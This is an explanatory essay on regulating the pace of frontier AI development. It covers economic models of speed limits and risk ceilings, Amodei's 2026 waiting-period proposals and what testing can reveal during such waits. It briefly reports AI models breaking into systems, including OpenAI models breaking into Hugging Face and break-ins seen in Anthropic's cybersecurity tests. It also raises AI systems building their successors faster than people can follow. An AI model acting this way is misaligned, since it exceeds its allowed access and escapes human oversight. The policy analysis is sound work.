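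A firm that goes more slowly than the cap allows must therefore have information that worries it despite its tendency to take too much risk. It may also go slowly because it expects to learn more soon. Going slowly preserves the option to stop, which is worth at least as much to the regulator as to the firm because society bears more of the harm. If the technology turns out to be safe, society loses some early benefits, but on average the firm's caution doesn't make society worse off.

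The same reasoning explains why the regulator keeps to the rule. Under many other rules, a firm might stop in the hope of getting better terms. Under the speed limit, a regulator who sees a firm stop early infers that the firm has already reached or passed the level the regulator would choose if it had the firm's information, so the regulator has no reason to offer better terms.

Both theorems depend on strong assumptions. The regulator wants what is best for society, can observe the technology's level and can enforce the cap. There is only one firm, which knows everything the regulator knows, starts from the same beliefs and wants at least as much risk as society does. A harmful technology is harmful at every level, so the model has no threshold above which a safe technology becomes fatal. Harm is a loss in each period rather than extinction, so people survive to use what they learn. The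 theorems show what form the limit should take, but its size depends on the regulator's estimates of the danger and the benefits.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, covers only learning by doing. It recommends capping the total quantity of the technology and adjusting the cap as the firm's development produces new evidence. Waiting produces no evidence in that model, so once a firm reaches a cap that the regulator doesn't want to raise, the cap never changes again. In the 2026 model, a firm stuck at the cap may be able to continue a year later because people have learned more about the level it has already reached.

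The earlier paper also shows that, without a cap, a firm that learns as it develops can produce worse results than one that learns nothing. Suppose a firm becomes slightly more confident with each stretch of development that passes without a disaster. Its confidence may grow just fast enough to keep it going when a regulator with the same belief would stop. Even a small difference in their attitudes to risk can then lead to extremely bad results. Koh and Sanguanmoo direct this argument at AI executives who say that releasing systems gradually and learning from experience will keep those systems safe.

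According to the same paper, regulators around the world had started about 100 sandbox schemes by 2023. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, required every member state to set one up for AI by August 2026. The paper argues that its moving cap broadly resembles these schemes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 paper also covers the case where people may be able to make a harmful technology safe over time. An adjusted speed limit still has both properties in that case. However, they do not call for an immediate slowdown. In the June version, they judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm. The next month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

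### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

A cap that depends on evidence could delay development for years if the evidence never improves, and a rival country might pull ahead in that time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling while also keeping delay below a limit. That depends on how much protection each month of safety research provides, which nobody knows.

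In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. Danger comes from state risk and step risk, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. The numerical scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The regulator allows a delay of 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up.

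Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the research has to halve the danger almost six times. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At the fitted value, a developer that used all its computing power for safety would need about 17 months. It has at most 30 months, so productivity must be at least 57 percent of the fitted value. Below that, no rule can meet both requirements.

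Gan then describes a plan, "learn-then-replay", that can keep both promises under a slightly stricter condition. The developer uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original full-speed path one year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after the year the developer has four times as much and needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. It puts the rest into safety research. This plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

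| Plan | Productivity of safety research (fitted value = 100%) | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of service value over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The 75 and 8 percent figures assume different productivities, and going at full speed would be even more dangerous at the lower productivity. The 13 percent figure also doesn't show how the loss is spread over time. Customers would get no service for the first 30 months. A company and its customers seem very unlikely to accept this unless a strong government backs the rule.

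Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce the loss from making the promises. A regulator that can only rule out a productivity below 69 percent has to impose the 12-month plan. If it could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the 7.5-month plan would be enough, and the loss would fall from 13 to 4.1 percent. This is a reason to measure how well safety research works before writing the rule.

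None of these inputs is estimated from data. The AI Futures Project judged that requiring developers to prove their systems safe would cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent, and Gan gets the fitted productivity by treating this reduction as the effect of a one-year pause. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent, but using a lower risk doesn't change the required productivities, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. More importantly, Gan assumes that everything developers learn about today's systems also helps make much stronger ones safe. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as systems get stronger, the 12-month plan requires safety research to be more productive than the fitted value.

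The ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plan's total risk is much lower only because the risk stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start. It cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent if the developer moves its capability research into safety. Bostrom expects safety research to work better on more advanced systems, which would favour a later pause. Gan finds that the start is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also fades, the best time moves to month nine, when a pause lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

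### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI also promised to slow down and paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September, company leaders signed a safety accord with President Trump, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

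*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies who have roughly the same access as employees. The law would also let the government block dangerous models. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

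The plan would slow development with a waiting period, to prevent AI systems from designing their own successors faster than people can follow. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. It has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

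Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, Amodei's waiting period doesn't cap how capable the next model can be, and the developer can keep working on that model with help from its older models. The period starts as a fixed number of days, but the agency can extend it, so its length can depend partly on evidence.

Many critics think the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The Project would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown during the pause, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85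 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

Others object to having a law at all. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that in September David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Amodei to go ahead and slow down and to stop pretending that companies needed permission. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that safety was the companies' responsibility. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that by December Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

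Sacks is right that companies can slow down without a law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is credible because their regulator doesn't want to raise the cap early. But a limit that a company sets for itself lacks this source of credibility. A company that wants to take more risk than society does will want to raise its own cap exactly when the cap matters, and competition adds to the temptation.

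In December Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that a leading company will help write rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Risk assessments and resident evaluators fit this description better than a waiting period does, because they could burden a small developer more than a large one. A waiting period would mainly hold back whichever company was ahead, provided it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day version does. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both positions would leave Anthropic open to further regulation and lawsuits.

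However, regulatory capture would be a serious problem for any rule that changes with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator that wants what is best for society. A captured regulator could raise the cap whenever the leading company asked and present the change as a response to new evidence. A fixed rule would make this harder.

### What each delay would let people learn

A waiting period can delay advanced AI by more than its own length, because each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that AI that outperforms top experts would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later with a wait of 60 to 90 days, and about four weeks later with a 14-day wait. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

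*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is this short because researchers would keep using their best older model, which is only slightly weaker. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

Combining Lifland's delays with Gan's fitted productivity gives a rough estimate of how much safer each delay could make AI. The calculation assumes that all of the delay comes at the start, that developers do the usual amount of safety research and that waiting adds no danger. These assumptions favor short delays as well as long ones.

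| Rule | Delay to AI that outperforms top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | None | 75% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 72% |
| 60-day wait | 3.5 months | 64% |
| 90-day wait | 5 months | 59% |
| Any rule that gains one year | 12 months | 39% |
| Any rule that gains two years | 24 months | 16% |

If safety research achieves nothing, these gains disappear, and delay may even make AI more dangerous. Gan studies a much longer lag on the models that developers use for research, long enough to delay development by a year. The lag slows progress most near the end, when the systems in use are most dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag adds 17 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

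How much people could learn about the danger depends on the kind of evidence. They would learn almost nothing from ninety days without a catastrophe, since even ten years without one would barely help them distinguish a 1 percent annual hazard from a 2 percent one.

Developers could learn much more from tests, and for some tests the number of runs matters more than the number of days. If a problem occurred as often as the break-ins in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, about once in 23,500 runs, a developer would need about 70,000 independent runs for a 95 percent chance of it occurring at least once. The developer could do 5,000 runs a day for 14 days or fewer than 1,200 a day for 60 days, given enough computing power. It would also have to notice the problem before the wait ended, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its break-ins.

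Other problems take time to develop, no matter how many tests are run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum test period that might start at 10 days and rise to 90. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that arise when many agents work together, a task takes a long time or a model keeps memories. A test of how a model behaves over a month of work would not fit in a 14-day wait, but two in a row would fit in 60 days. Slow laboratory trials, such as those on biological weapons, would also help only if they finished before the wait ended.

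The results must also be able to change what happens next. Under Amodei's plan, the agency could extend the wait after a bad result, and the government could block the model. Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor.

Amodei favours a main rule that blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, while the AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's rule responds to evidence, but someone has to judge whether safety has improved enough. An inspector could enforce a computing cap without making that judgment, though it may be hard to tell safety research from capability research. The cap would slow development even if tests were uninformative, but the regulator would still need reliable evidence of safety to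 know when to raise it.
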